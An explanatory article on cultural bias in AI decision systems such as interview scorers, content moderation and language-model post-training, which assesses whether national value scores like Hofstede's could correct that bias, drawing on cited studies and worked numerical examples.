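# Cultural bias in AI decision systems, and whether national value scores can correct it

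## What cultural bias in a decision system is, and the proposed remedy

Cultural bias in an AI decision system is a systematic difference in how the system treats or serves people, caused by cultural assumptions built into it. A decision system is any software that turns information about a person into a score, label, ranking or recommendation that affects them, such as a program that ranks job applicants or suggests a diagnosis. Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson (2022) point out in *Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence* that developers in a few countries produce most AI, while people with quite different values and habits use it.

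One proposed remedy is to adjust a system to fit the user's country, using published scores for national values. Social scientists have surveyed values around the world for decades and have scored countries on scales such as individualism. Judging this remedy requires being clear about what a culture is and which fault the adjustment would correct.

### Culture and country

Culture here means the values, norms, knowledge and ways of communicating that a group shares and passes on. *Culture and International Usability Testing* cites a published list of more than 200 definitions of culture and adopts the one by Geert Hofstede, the Dutch social psychologist behind the best-known country scores. He defines culture as a "collective programming of the mind" that separates one group or category of people from another, without specifying what kind of group.

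A cultural group can be a nation, a region, a religious community or a diaspora spread over several states. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises several tests of AI for assuming that each country has one culture, which hides the ethnic, linguistic and religious differences within it. Language is also an unreliable proxy for culture. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) observes that a medical question in Spanish might come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, who differ in their beliefs about health and in the care they can get.

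Researchers use these stand-ins mostly because the data are already labeled that way. *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of work on the cultural abilities of language software, found that 72.8% of papers used language as the main proxy for culture, 22.2% used a country or region, and 5% used something else. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) rejects fixed labels and treats culture as a process that people enact. If that is right, engineers cannot look up a single cultural setting for each person.

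Still, nationality is related to people's values. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used the answers of 500 people in five countries from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The World Values Survey is a repeated academic survey of values based on national samples in about 120 countries and territories. A simple statistical classifier identified a person's country correctly 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The classifier used each person's whole set of answers, so the result does not show that any single scale can distinguish the people of one country from those of another.

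### Inside a decision system

Autoview, an automated video-interview product from the assessment firm Aspiring Minds, is a good example. *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring* (Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues, 2022) studied it using data supplied by the firm, where two of the paper's five authors worked. An applicant answers questions on a webcam, and the recording is the system's *input*. Autoview transcribes the words, scores them for workplace skills and job knowledge, and uses facial expressions as cues to soft skills.

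This kind of software also needs *labels*, the verdicts it learns to reproduce. For an interview scorer, these are typically grades that people gave to earlier interviews. The system learns from them to give each new applicant a *score*, and the employer sets a *threshold* above which an applicant goes through.

The label deserves the most suspicion of the four, because a grade is someone's opinion of merit, which is not observed directly. Teodorescu and colleagues recruited graders in the United States and India and found that graders can differ systematically. A scorer could therefore reproduce its labels perfectly and still misjudge people because the graders misjudged them.

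Much of the data and research behind AI systems comes from populations that psychologists call WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The term was first used to criticise research samples, but it applies reasonably well to AI. PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences among chatbot answers, was meant to be broad and covers 75 countries, yet Agarwal and colleagues note that over 40% of its participants came from the United States and Britain. Carman and Peters (2024), in *AI: Study shows pro-western cultural bias*, report that most studies of how AI systems should explain their decisions sampled only Western populations.

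### The performance gap and the value gap

A performance gap is a difference between cultural groups in how accurate or how well calibrated a system is. A system is well calibrated if the outcomes it predicts occur as often as its stated probabilities imply. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) measured a gap in accuracy with questions about everyday life, such as which snack is most common among schoolchildren in a given country. Local people supplied the accepted answers. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, answered 85.2% of the questions correctly for Singapore, 72% for Australia and 43.4% for Morocco. Language cannot explain these differences, since all the questions and answers were in English. A simple split between Western and non-Western countries does not explain them either, since the model scored 59% for Sweden and 61.2% for the Philippines. An earlier study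 cited in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap, with models correctly answering 79% of questions about everyday American culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

A value gap is a difference between the values that a system's outputs express and those that a population reports. There may be no right answer in such cases. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked six image generators for scenes that left a question of values open, such as a teacher and students communicating in a classroom. The teacher might lead while pupils raise their hands, or might lean in to listen to one of them. Across 960 scenarios, the generators favoured equality over hierarchy and personal autonomy over duty to the group. Setting the scene in China changed the strength of these leanings more than their direction. AI models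 judged the images and agreed with human reviewers 84.2% of the time on a sample of 60, so the measurement is only decent. For a population that prefers a firmer hierarchy, the leaning towards equality is a value gap, although no single picture is a mistake.

A system can have either fault without the other. An image generator might draw Chinese and American classrooms equally well but give both an informal, egalitarian teacher. A transcription program might make far more errors with one dialect than another while expressing no values at all. Fixing one fault does not necessarily fix the other. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared two families of language models with World Values Survey data and found that better command of a language did not reliably bring a model's answers closer to the values of that language's speakers.

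The proposed remedy uses national value scores, which most directly address a value gap. But a score for how individualist Morocco is won't help a model work out what Moroccan children eat between meals.

### Three meanings of fairness

People who ask for a system that is fair across cultures may want any of three things. The first is equal error rates, which means the system wrongly rejects the same share of qualified people in every group and wrongly accepts the same share of unqualified ones. The second is that people of equal ability get the same score wherever they come from. The third is a match with a population's values. *LLM-GLOBE* (2024), which tests language models against a survey of managers' values, first considers fairness as neutrality between cultures and then argues for systems that adapt to each culture.

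An invented example shows that a scorer can give people of equal merit equal chances and still wrongly reject more qualified people from one country than from another. Countries A and B each have 100 qualified applicants. In A, 20 are borderline, meaning only just good enough for the job, and 80 are clearly good. In B, 60 are borderline and 40 are clearly good. A scorer that ignores nationality passes everyone who is clearly good and, because interviews are noisy, only half of the borderline group. It therefore wrongly rejects 10 qualified people in A and 30 in B.

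To bring B's figure down to 10, the employer would have to reject only one in six of B's borderline applicants while still rejecting half of A's. The error rates would then match, but borderline applicants would have a much better chance if they came from B. Suppose also that most people in B think self-praise should count against a candidate. A scorer that followed this view might reject 10 of B's 40 clearly good applicants for boasting. Compared with the original scorer, wrongful rejections in B would rise from 30 to 40, and two equally able people would get different results because one of them boasted.

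Other measures have this problem too. Teodorescu and colleagues count more than 20 fairness criteria in the technical literature, with no consensus on which to use when. *Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation* (Du, Dwork and colleagues, 2026) notes that desirable group criteria can contradict one another whenever a classifier is imperfect. Even equalizing error rates involves a choice of values, since Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that cultures may differ in how bad they consider a false acceptance compared with a false rejection.

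### The interview example

Suppose an employer uses a scorer trained on interviews rated by graders in a self-promoting culture, but the employer's applicants live in a country where people are, on average, more modest. Two equally skilled applicants describe the same project. One says that she led it and cut costs by a third. The other says that the team finished on time. The pass mark is 0.60, so the first applicant passes with 0.72 and the second fails with 0.55.

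A candidate's style affects how human judges rate them. In *Self-promoting and modest job applicants in different cultures*, Schmid Mast, Frauendorfer and Popovic (2011) compared recruiters from Switzerland and Canada, expecting the recruiters' own culture to affect their judgments. An actor played the candidate in both a modest and a self-promoting manner, using scripts that kept the facts the same. Overall, The Psychologist reported, recruiters gave the self-promoter higher ratings for likelihood of hiring. Automated scores also differed in *Invisible Filters*, where language models scored transcripts from Indian job seekers lower than those from British job seekers.

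Du and colleagues distinguish two effects of modesty in an interview. It changes the tone of people's answers, which software could in principle even out by rewriting them all in one style. It also leads people to leave out relevant facts, which later processing cannot restore. The second applicant above, for example, may never have mentioned the savings.

Whether the lower score is an error depends on the job. Self-promotion is probably irrelevant to an accountant's work, so a scorer that rewards it has a performance gap. Some self-promotion may be part of a salesperson's skill, and employers and applicants could then reasonably disagree about how much it should count.

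The evidence is also mixed on whether applicants from less individualist countries are more modest. Du and colleagues cite research that finds they are, including studies in which East Asian employees underrated their own performance. But when Sandal, van de Vijver and colleagues surveyed 3,509 students in ten countries for *Intended Self-Presentation Tactics in Job Interviews*, those from cultures that stress hierarchy and embeddedness in a group attached more importance to self-presentation tactics. The American sample was the exception. The survey measured stated intentions, and behaviour in a real interview may differ. Modesty also varies within a country. Du and colleagues quote LinkedIn's finding that American women list 11% fewer skills on their profiles than men in similar jobs with similar experience.

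### The remedy and its four tests

A national value score is a number that places a country on a value dimension, based on the average survey answers of people there. Hofstede's scores run from 0 to 100 on six dimensions and began with surveys of IBM staff between 1967 and 1973. The relevant dimension here is individualism, which is high where people put personal goals and independence first, and low where loyalty to a family or other group comes first. The simplest form of the remedy is to look up the individualism score of the applicant's country and, if it is lower than that of the country where the scorer's training data came from, add points or lower the pass mark.

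The correction is attractive because the scores are public and cover about a hundred countries, the system doesn't need retraining, and the employer needs to know only where the applicant comes from. If modesty does vary with individualism, the correction is at least in the right direction.

The interview scorer is hypothetical, but engineers already build the look-up into software:

- *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) turns Hofstede scores into phrases such as "moderately collective" and adds them to a language model's instructions.
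- *Towards a unified user modeling language for engineering human centered AI systems* (2025) proposes a standard user profile that records Hofstede's dimensions as the culture of the individual user.
- Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Box Me In*, built a conversational system that mixes several countries' Hofstede profiles and reweights them as the conversation goes on. They concede that country profiles may be too coarse for one person, and so blend in the style that the person actually shows.

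The remedy must pass four tests to make the interview fairer, and one is whether the scores are good measurements. Two public tables of "Hofstede" scores currently disagree. *Launching new Hofstede culture comparison tool*, on the website that hosts the original data, criticizes the consultancy The Culture Factor for switching to newer individualism data, which put Japan above the United States. The University of Sussex's summary, *New Global Study debunks East vs West Cultural Stereotypes*, reports a difference of only 2.2 points between the two countries on a 100-point scale. A Japanese applicant assessed by an American-trained scorer might receive a large bonus or none, depending on which table the engineer used.

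Even if the table is right about a country, it may not describe the applicant in front of the camera. The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions* caution that not everyone reflects their country's culture. *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2022) reports Hofstede's position that the survey questions cannot yield scores for individuals, but still gave each participant their country's scores. In the interview, a boastful applicant from a modest country would receive both the bonus and the reward for boasting, while a shy American would receive neither.

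A bonus based on national value scores will certainly change the results, but it might not make them more accurate. It gives the same increase to a skilled applicant who left out her achievements and an unskilled applicant who had none to mention.

Finally, a national average may not be the right standard. Agarwal and colleagues asked evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of values in their country, and deliberately did not ask which one they agreed with. An assistant could do well by this measure and still give an Indian user advice that she and a large minority of other Indians would reject.

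## How a system takes on its builders' cultural assumptions

A bonus based on a national value score changes an applicant's result at the end of the process, but the assumptions it should offset enter at several points while people are building the system. It helps to know where the error entered, because a scorer trained on too few modest applicants has a different fault from one trained by graders who disliked modesty.

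### Choosing what to predict

Before collecting data, developers decide what the system should predict. An employer can't measure "hireable" directly, so it has to use a substitute, such as an interviewer's grade, a manager's rating a year later or how long the person stays. Each substitute favours some kinds of behaviour. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of direct eye contact, which many people in Western countries associate with confidence and some people in Japan find disrespectful. If the employer counts steady eye contact as a sign of a good candidate, a Japanese applicant who looks away out of politeness loses points even when the software measures her gaze perfectly.

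The label "offensive" is just as ambiguous. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a test of AI risk across cultures and languages, asks raters separately whether an answer is safe and whether it is appropriate in the local culture, because a harmless answer can still break a religious taboo or a rule of etiquette. If a developer collects only one "offensive" label, the system cannot separate the two judgments later.

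Software that explains its own decisions is a well-documented case. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviewed 206 user studies of such software from 2012 to 2022. In 88.8% of them, the explanations cited factors inside the system, much as one might explain a person's action by her beliefs. Psychological studies, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s, found that Americans tend to explain behaviour this way, while participants in India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China more often cited circumstances and social roles, for example that a nurse helps a patient because that is a nurse's job.

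Only 3.4% of the user studies considered explanations that cite factors such as social rules or context, and none tested whether people respond differently to the two kinds. The designers had therefore assumed what makes a good explanation without testing it. They may still have been right, since the psychological studies were about explaining people, not software. Peters and Carman acknowledge that nobody has the data to determine this.

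### Collecting the data

Developers then gather examples, usually from wherever they are plentiful, and assume that behaviour there is typical of behaviour elsewhere. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) compared seven earlier datasets for training software to detect abusive posts. All seven took posts from Twitter, whose largest national group of users was American, so their content was probably mostly American. Only one included its annotators' countries of residence.

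A classifier has little basis for judging a name or an insult that was missing from its training examples. To fill this gap, Lee and colleagues asked people in Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa which groups were common targets of abuse in their country and which words the abusers used. They then collected 150 posts from each country, including South African posts about the EFF, a political party, and Singaporean posts attacking Malays. The interview scorer could have a similar gap if few of the successful applicants in its training set gave credit to their team.

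### Labelling

Lee and colleagues added these 600 posts to 980 from an existing, mainly North American dataset. Five annotators from each of the four countries and the United States then marked every post as hateful or not, and the majority's answer became that country's label. All the posts were in English and all the annotators had read the same definition of hate speech, but all five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Australia and Britain agreed with each other on 83.7%, and Singapore and South Africa on 74.0%.

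Any two small groups of people will disagree about some posts, so the team also compared random groups of five annotators drawn from all the countries, repeating the draw 100,000 times. Average agreement between countries was 2.58 standard deviations below average agreement between random groups, so nationality made a difference. After reading the disputed posts, the team thought annotators had mostly differed over sarcasm and divisive topics.

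A developer who needs one label per post has to pick one when readers disagree. If the annotators are all American, their majority verdict is recorded as the correct answer, the classifier learns to reproduce it, and a Singaporean reader's different verdict counts as a mistake in any test against those labels.

These results give some support for using national value scores. Pairs of countries further apart on a standard index of cultural distance, based on Hofstede scores, also agreed less about hate speech (a correlation of −0.66). But five countries make only ten pairs, and each country appears in four of them, so one unusual country could account for much of the pattern.

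Labels also differed significantly by race, gender and education. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that raters' moral values predict their safety labels better than broad demographic categories do, though it defends those categories as a cheaper substitute. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which is about slurs reclaimed by the communities they target, argues that simply pooling labels by group misses the disagreement within each group. A "Singaporean label", for example, is the majority vote of five people.

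### Pretraining a language model

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. No one labels this text, so the cultural assumptions come from the people who wrote it and from the developers' choice of sources and languages.

Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, audited Western and Chinese models and found that Western models consistently gave priority to individualistic ideas such as "Autonomy", while Chinese models favored relational ones such as "Harmony". They attribute this difference to "cultural imprinting", first in pretraining and then in training on human feedback.

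The contrast does not show whether the builders or the language of the data made the difference, because the two usually change together. *LLM-GLOBE* defines an American model as one that an American organisation developed and trained mainly on English, and a Chinese model as one that a Chinese organisation developed and trained mainly on Chinese. *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (2025) sorts models by their training text instead, but a model trained mostly on Chinese text usually comes from a Chinese company. Separating the two influences would take something like one company training two models that differ only in the language of their training data.

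*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that the builder's country does not have a large effect on a model's values. The researchers put moral questions to ten American and ten Chinese models and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. Both groups of models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On questions from the World Values Survey, the models' similarity to American respondents exceeded their similarity to Chinese respondents by 0.30, on a scale from −1 to 1. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. The language of the question had a slightly larger effect than the company's country, but both effects were small.

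The two findings are compatible, because Chinese models could stress harmony more than American models do and still resemble American respondents more than Chinese ones. Haslett and colleagues varied the language of the questions but not of the training text, so they cannot say why the Chinese models lean towards American answers. Perhaps Chinese and American companies train on much the same English web pages. Kan and colleagues' audit is best read as showing that the two groups of models differ, without establishing why.

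### Training on human feedback

Developers then train the model further to give the kind of answers they want, a stage called post-training. In one common method, human raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method relies on the assumption that the raters' preferences are right for every user.

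This method can turn a slight preference into a near-certainty. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the model gave answer *y* before this training, and *r*(*y*) the reward for that answer. Training ideally makes the new probability proportional to

*p*(*y*) × exp(*β r*(*y*)),

where *β* sets how hard the training pushes for reward, as against staying close to the original model. Suppose a model is equally likely to give an individualist or a collectivist answer, and the individualist one earns 0.1 more reward. At *β* = 5 the odds become exp(0.5), or about 1.6 to 1, so the individualist answer appears 62% of the time. At *β* = 50 the odds are about 148 to 1, and the collectivist answer all but disappears.

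*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) examines whether one-sided training affects only the answer a model gives by default, when nobody specifies a perspective, or also its ability to take another perspective on request. This matters because any correction that works through instructions, such as adding a phrase based on Hofstede scores to the prompt, fails if the model can no longer act on them.

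They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a Hofstede dimension. In one question on power distance, the choice is between defending your view against a team leader and deferring to the leader's experience. They trained a separate copy of a model towards each end of each dimension, which made twelve runs for the six dimensions. They kept 1,536 questions for testing, including every question about work and family, to see whether the effects spread to new topics.

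Dierking and colleagues tracked three things. One was how often the model's default answer matched the trained side. Another was steerability, the share of questions on which the model could follow an instruction to take either side. The last was recognition, the share on which it could tell which answer expressed which side. These are the averages for Llama-3.1, an older model from Meta:

| | Before training | After one-sided training | After retraining on recognition |
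|---|---|---|---|
| Default answer matches the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows either side when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises which answer is which | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The one-sided training presented the favoured answer as correct. The results were nearly the same on work and family, topics the model had never trained on, so it seems to have learned a general leaning. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-4 showed the same pattern. Training on human preferences also pushed models towards the favoured side and made them harder to steer.

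Dierking and colleagues found that when a model failed to follow a steering instruction on a question, it usually could not tell which answer fit the instruction, rather than recognizing that answer and choosing the other. They then retrained the one-sided models only to identify which answer expressed which side. This made the models steerable again and mostly left their default answers unchanged. This result does not quite prove that lost recognition caused the failures, because the recognition questions and the steering instructions had similar wording.

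The team also simulated disagreement among raters by reversing the preferred answer on some of the training questions. With a 75/25 split and the strongest optimization for reward, the model's default matched the majority side on 93% of questions, about the same as the 92% it reached with unanimous raters. The reward model had learned to prefer the majority's side almost everywhere, including on new questions, so a quarter of the raters can disagree with almost no effect on the default answers. With a 55/45 split, the default matched the majority on 70% of questions.

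Other results in the paper are milder. A judge model rated Llama-3.1's free-text answers from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. When the model was told to argue against its training, its answers scored 5.1, down from 6.3 before the training, so it could still argue the other side. The team also tried American survey questions that divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans. On these questions, steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%.

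Each configuration ran only once, and GPT-4 wrote the CDEval questions, which students then checked. The experiment shows what one-sided training can do, but commercial post-training combines many aims, so it doesn't show how much the same effect has occurred in the assistants people use.

Dierking and colleagues propose a way to keep several perspectives in a model's default answers. The developer sets a target *q*, the share of answers that should express each perspective, and training penalises departures from it. If ordinary training would give a perspective the share *p*, its ideal share under the penalty is proportional to *p*^(1−*α*) × *q*^*α*, where *α* runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the strength of the penalty. For example, if a model would give individualist answers 95% of the time and the target is 50%, an *α* of one half would reduce the individualist share to 81%. In two preliminary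 trials, the method moved a model's answers closer to the target.

Someone still has to choose the target, and the paper leaves that question to later research. A developer could take the target from a country's answers to the World Values Survey, which would build national averages into the training.

The answers used in training may matter more than the training method. *Cross-cultural value alignment frameworks for responsible AI governance* (2025) found that fine-tuning on diverse datasets preserved more cultural variation than training on human feedback did. But in Dierking and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on one-sided answers eliminated the variation at least as thoroughly as training on human feedback did.

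### Testing

A system that passes its tests goes into use, so the tests determine which faults anyone notices. Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *WEIRD FAccTs*, examined papers from FAccT, the leading conference on fairness in AI. Of the 128 papers from 2018 to 2022 that used data about people from identifiable countries, 84% drew only on Western participants and 63% only on Americans.

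Americans made up 93.6% of all participants, mostly because papers repeatedly used a few American datasets, such as Adult, which contains census records, and COMPAS, which covers criminal defendants. Septiandri and colleagues counted a dataset again each time a paper used it, so the 1,000 people in a German credit dataset counted as 13,000 participants because 13 papers used their data. This repetition is a problem for testing because a method for reducing bias can earn a good reputation by working repeatedly on data about the same Americans.

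Peters and Carman found a similar imbalance in research on explanations. Of the 107 studies that reported where their participants came from, 81.3% had only WEIRD samples, and 70.1% drew conclusions about "users" or "people" in general.

Newer counts suggest that the imbalance persists but varies by field:

- *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (2024) reviewed studies of recommendation software that explains its suggestions. Of the 74 that reported a location, 24 recruited participants in the United States and six in China, the next most common country.
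- *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on trust in robots and other artificial agents, found a more even spread, with 16 studies involving American participants, 15 conducted in Europe and 12 in Asia.
- Shrestha and colleagues counted authors in 692 publications on AI bias. The United States accounted for 48.7% of the papers by first author, and for 58.3% in general fairness research, which supplies many of the definitions and test sets that other fields use.

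Where an author is based is a better guide to who decides what fairness tests should look for than to whom a paper studied, since a researcher in Boston may work with data from Kenya. Prabhakaran and colleagues observe that tests of language models for racial bias often rely on terms from the American context, such as "African American". A model could pass such a test and still discriminate by caste. In *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?*, Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026) add that testers often use a majority group's results as the benchmark, so that any difference from the majority looks like a deficiency. Their position paper does not measure this, but the interview scorer shows how it could happen. If the testers treat the grades of self-promoting applicants as normal, modest applicants will seem to perform badly.

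### What more data can repair

Prabhakaran and colleagues describe several harms that occur when a system's assumptions do not fit its users, and three of them call for different repairs. The simplest is *worse performance*. For example, a vision system might fail to recognise a woomera, an Australian spear-thrower, in a photo. *Imposed categories* arise when developers build their own way of classifying the world into a system used on people who classify things differently. *Violated norms* include text that mixes sacred and profane words, which some communities would find offensive even if most users did not. The paper also lists gaps in safety, such as a pedestrian detector trained on Western streets that fails where people cross the road differently, and cultural erasure, such as an image generator that reduces Islam to a picture of a mosque. It argues from examples and does not measure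 how common these harms are.

More data is a good remedy for worse performance. Photos of woomeras and posts from Singapore fill gaps left in data collection, and more text from a region can do the same in pretraining. But Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) found in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that values are harder to shift this way.

Data alone cannot determine what the system should predict. Suppose that 70% of graders in country A prefer the self-promoting applicant, compared with 30% in country B. An employer with 1,000 graders in A and 100 in B will find that 66% prefer her. With 1,000 in each country the figure is 50%, which describes neither country, and hiring more graders in equal numbers only makes that estimate more precise. The employer has to decide whose opinion counts for this job. More data doesn't correct imposed categories either, because the new examples are sorted into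 the same wrong categories.

More data would only partly solve the problems with labelling. More annotators in Singapore would show more reliably what Singaporeans find hateful, and a developer could keep a separate label for each country. But the developer would still have to decide which label to apply when an Australian reads a Singaporean's post. A developer who collects feedback from a wider range of raters would also have to change the training method, because ordinary training can erase a minority's preferences even when the data include them. Local test data can reveal gaps in accuracy, but not which errors are worse.

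Sometimes an employer can choose a target that depends less on culture. An accountant's error rate on a trial task depends little on how she presents herself. A salesperson's sales figures would still reflect local attitudes to boasting, but these would be the attitudes of customers, which the employer has good reason to care about.

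## Measured gaps in interviews, mood inference, moderation and everyday knowledge

Most studies of AI systems across cultures find that a system scored people from one country lower, or answered more questions about that country wrongly. They have nothing like trial-task results for every applicant, which would let an employer check whether a low interview score was a mistake. Readers therefore have to work out how much of the difference comes from cultural assumptions and how much from language, equipment or how participants were chosen.

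### Interviews

*Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest real counterpart to the interview example. The researchers recruited 100 job seekers in India and 100 in Britain and Ireland, who each answered five questions on a webcam. One was a request to introduce themselves, and the researchers drew the other four at random from a pool on topics such as work experience and leadership. They transcribed the recordings with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition program, and replaced names, cities and organisations with placeholders. Technical problems reduced the sample to 99 Indian and 95 UK transcripts.

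GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two language models that are now old, then played a recruiter screening for an unspecified professional job. They rated each transcript from 1 to 5 on hireability, positive impression, self-promotion and storytelling. Median scores ranged from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and from 2.75 to 3.25 for the UK ones.

The published test statistics also imply how often a randomly chosen UK transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen Indian one, counting ties as half. With no gap, the figure would be 50%.

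| | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 76% | 80% |
| Positive impression | 77% | 80% |
| Self-promotion | 61% | 53% |
| Storytelling | 79% | 75% |

All these gaps are statistically significant except Gemini's for self-promotion. The proposed remedy, a bonus based on individualism scores, assumes that applicants from less individualist countries lose points by underselling themselves. If modesty had caused the Indian applicants' low scores, the self-promotion gap would probably be large, but it is the smallest in both columns.

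The team next tested whether the way people spoke explained the gap. They measured sentence length, readability, vocabulary variety (the number of different words divided by the total) and the frequency of hedging words such as "maybe" and assertive words such as "clearly". In a regression that held these features constant, UK transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability, 0.49 on positive impression, 0.28 on self-promotion and 0.83 on storytelling.

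Rao and colleagues conclude that the models reward sophisticated words and penalise long sentences, which could hurt speakers of formal Indian English. Their coefficients support only the point about words. The readability score they used is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word),

so sentence length enters the regression twice. Each extra word per sentence lowers hireability by 0.014 points directly. It also lowers readability by about one point, and each lost point of readability raises hireability by 0.016, so the two effects cancel almost exactly. Longer words do matter. An extra tenth of a syllable per word raises predicted hireability by about 0.14.

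The regression also linked a more varied vocabulary to lower scores for self-promotion and storytelling. This may be an effect of answer length, which the regression did not include. Speakers repeat common words, so the measure of variety falls as an answer gets longer, and the models may have given longer answers higher scores.

To test the effect of names, the team took 50 of the Indian transcripts and made eight versions of each, using Indian names that varied by gender, caste and region. GPT-4o scored all 400 versions. Caste and region made no significant difference. Gender had a small effect on hireability and positive impression, but a stricter follow-up test did not confirm it. The caste result is mildly reassuring, at least when a name is the only clue to caste. The researchers never swapped names between the two countries, so the test doesn't show whether an Indian name lowers an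 applicant's score compared with a British one. Names could not have caused the original gap, because those transcripts had none.

The larger problem is that the two groups differed in much more than culture. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23 at the researchers' own university. The UK participants all spoke English as their first language, and half were 30 or older. Storytelling had the largest gap after the regression accounted for language, and a 20-year-old student has less work experience to draw stories from.

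Speech recognition is another possible cause, because Whisper can be less accurate with non-Western accents. The researchers checked 30% of the transcripts and found that most errors were in names, which they had replaced anyway. Subtler errors could still have made some Indian answers look less fluent than they were.

No human recruiter rated the same interviews, and nobody measured how well the interviewees could do a job. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap may reflect real differences in performance. They still find it concerning, partly because they consider both groups randomly selected job seekers. But one group came from a single university and the other from an online research panel, so neither is a random sample of a country's applicants. The experiment provides good evidence that the models scored one set of interviews lower than the other, but little evidence about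 how much of the gap is a mistake, which an employer would need to know before adding a bonus.

### Mood inference

Some health apps try to infer a user's mood from phone data to avoid sending repeated questionnaires. *Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models* (Meegahapola, Droz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such a model still works in a country missing from its training data. The study followed 678 college students in China, Denmark, India, Italy, Mexico, Mongolia, Paraguay and Britain. The students reported their mood 329,974 times, while their phones logged steps, location, app use and other activity.

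One task was to separate negative moods from neutral or positive ones, and another was to tell all three apart. For the two-way task, the study's measure of accuracy is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen negative report a higher "negative" score than a randomly chosen neutral or positive one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

The best models, trained on data from the user's own country and some earlier data from that user, scored between 0.76 and 0.98 across the two tasks. Models trained on data from other countries, with none from the user, averaged between 0.46 and 0.55, which is about as good as guessing. Comparing these two results would exaggerate the effect of country, because only the first group had data from the user. When the models trained on other countries' data also had some of the user's data, they averaged between 0.66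 and 0.73, which is better than guessing but still worse than the models trained on data from the user's own country.

A single model trained on all eight countries, again with some personal data, scored 0.81. This is near the bottom of the range for single-country models but well above the scores of models with no local data. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from leaving a country out of the training data, and a developer could avoid much of it by collecting some data there.

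When countries were grouped by continent, the European model beat the eight-country model, but the Asian model did worse. Meegahapola and colleagues suggest that students in Denmark, Italy and Britain may have similar daily routines, while those in China, India and Mongolia have less in common.

Differences in routine don't always reflect culture, though. The researchers say that they equate country with culture for practical reasons, but students in different countries may also have different phones, timetables and weather. A low step count could be a sign of low mood in one country but of winter weather in Mongolia. Students may also differ in how readily they report a bad mood. The study is now four years old, so its results are weak evidence about current apps, but its comparison of local, pooled and foreign training data is still a good template for studies in other domains.

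To test software that infers feelings from faces, an evaluator could train a video-interview scorer such as Autoview in one country and test it in another, but would have to choose the labels carefully. In the mood study, the students reported how they felt. If onlookers label the faces instead, a drop in accuracy abroad could mean that people there show feelings differently or that the onlookers read faces differently.

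### Moderation

Because people in different countries disagree about what is offensive, a moderation classifier trained on one country's labels will make errors in another that better training on those labels cannot remove. On the hate-speech posts that Lee and colleagues collected, a classifier that reproduced Singapore's labels perfectly would be wrong 26.0% of the time by South Africa's labels. Between Australia and Britain, the figure would be 16.3%.

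Both figures overstate the differences users would notice. Even two five-person panels from the same country would disagree on some posts. The researchers also chose many of the posts because they related to commonly abused groups, so the two countries' verdicts would differ much less often on an ordinary feed, where most posts are harmless.

A human or AI moderator also has to know which behaviour people in a country consider unacceptable. Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, tested GPT-4o's knowledge of this with the plots of 80 films, 20 each from China, India, Iran and the United States. People from each country read the plots of its films and wrote short rules that the plots brought to mind, such as that it is immoral to have an affair while married. GPT-4o did the same. Other people from that country then rated every rule from 1 to 5 for how accurate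 it was and how specific it was to their culture.

GPT-4o's rules were about as accurate as the human ones for India, Iran and the United States, and 0.2 points less accurate for China. They were also slightly but significantly less specific to the culture. Telling the model to answer as someone from the country made no significant difference to accuracy or specificity. A moderation system with this kind of knowledge would probably catch behaviour that nearly everyone condemns but miss more of the breaches that only local people would notice.

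The set-up may have caused part of the gap in specificity. Before writing, the human participants answered questions about pictures of things such as national flags and festivals. Many lived in English-speaking countries, and the exercise was meant to bring their other culture to mind. It may also have prompted them to write more distinctively national rules than they otherwise would have.

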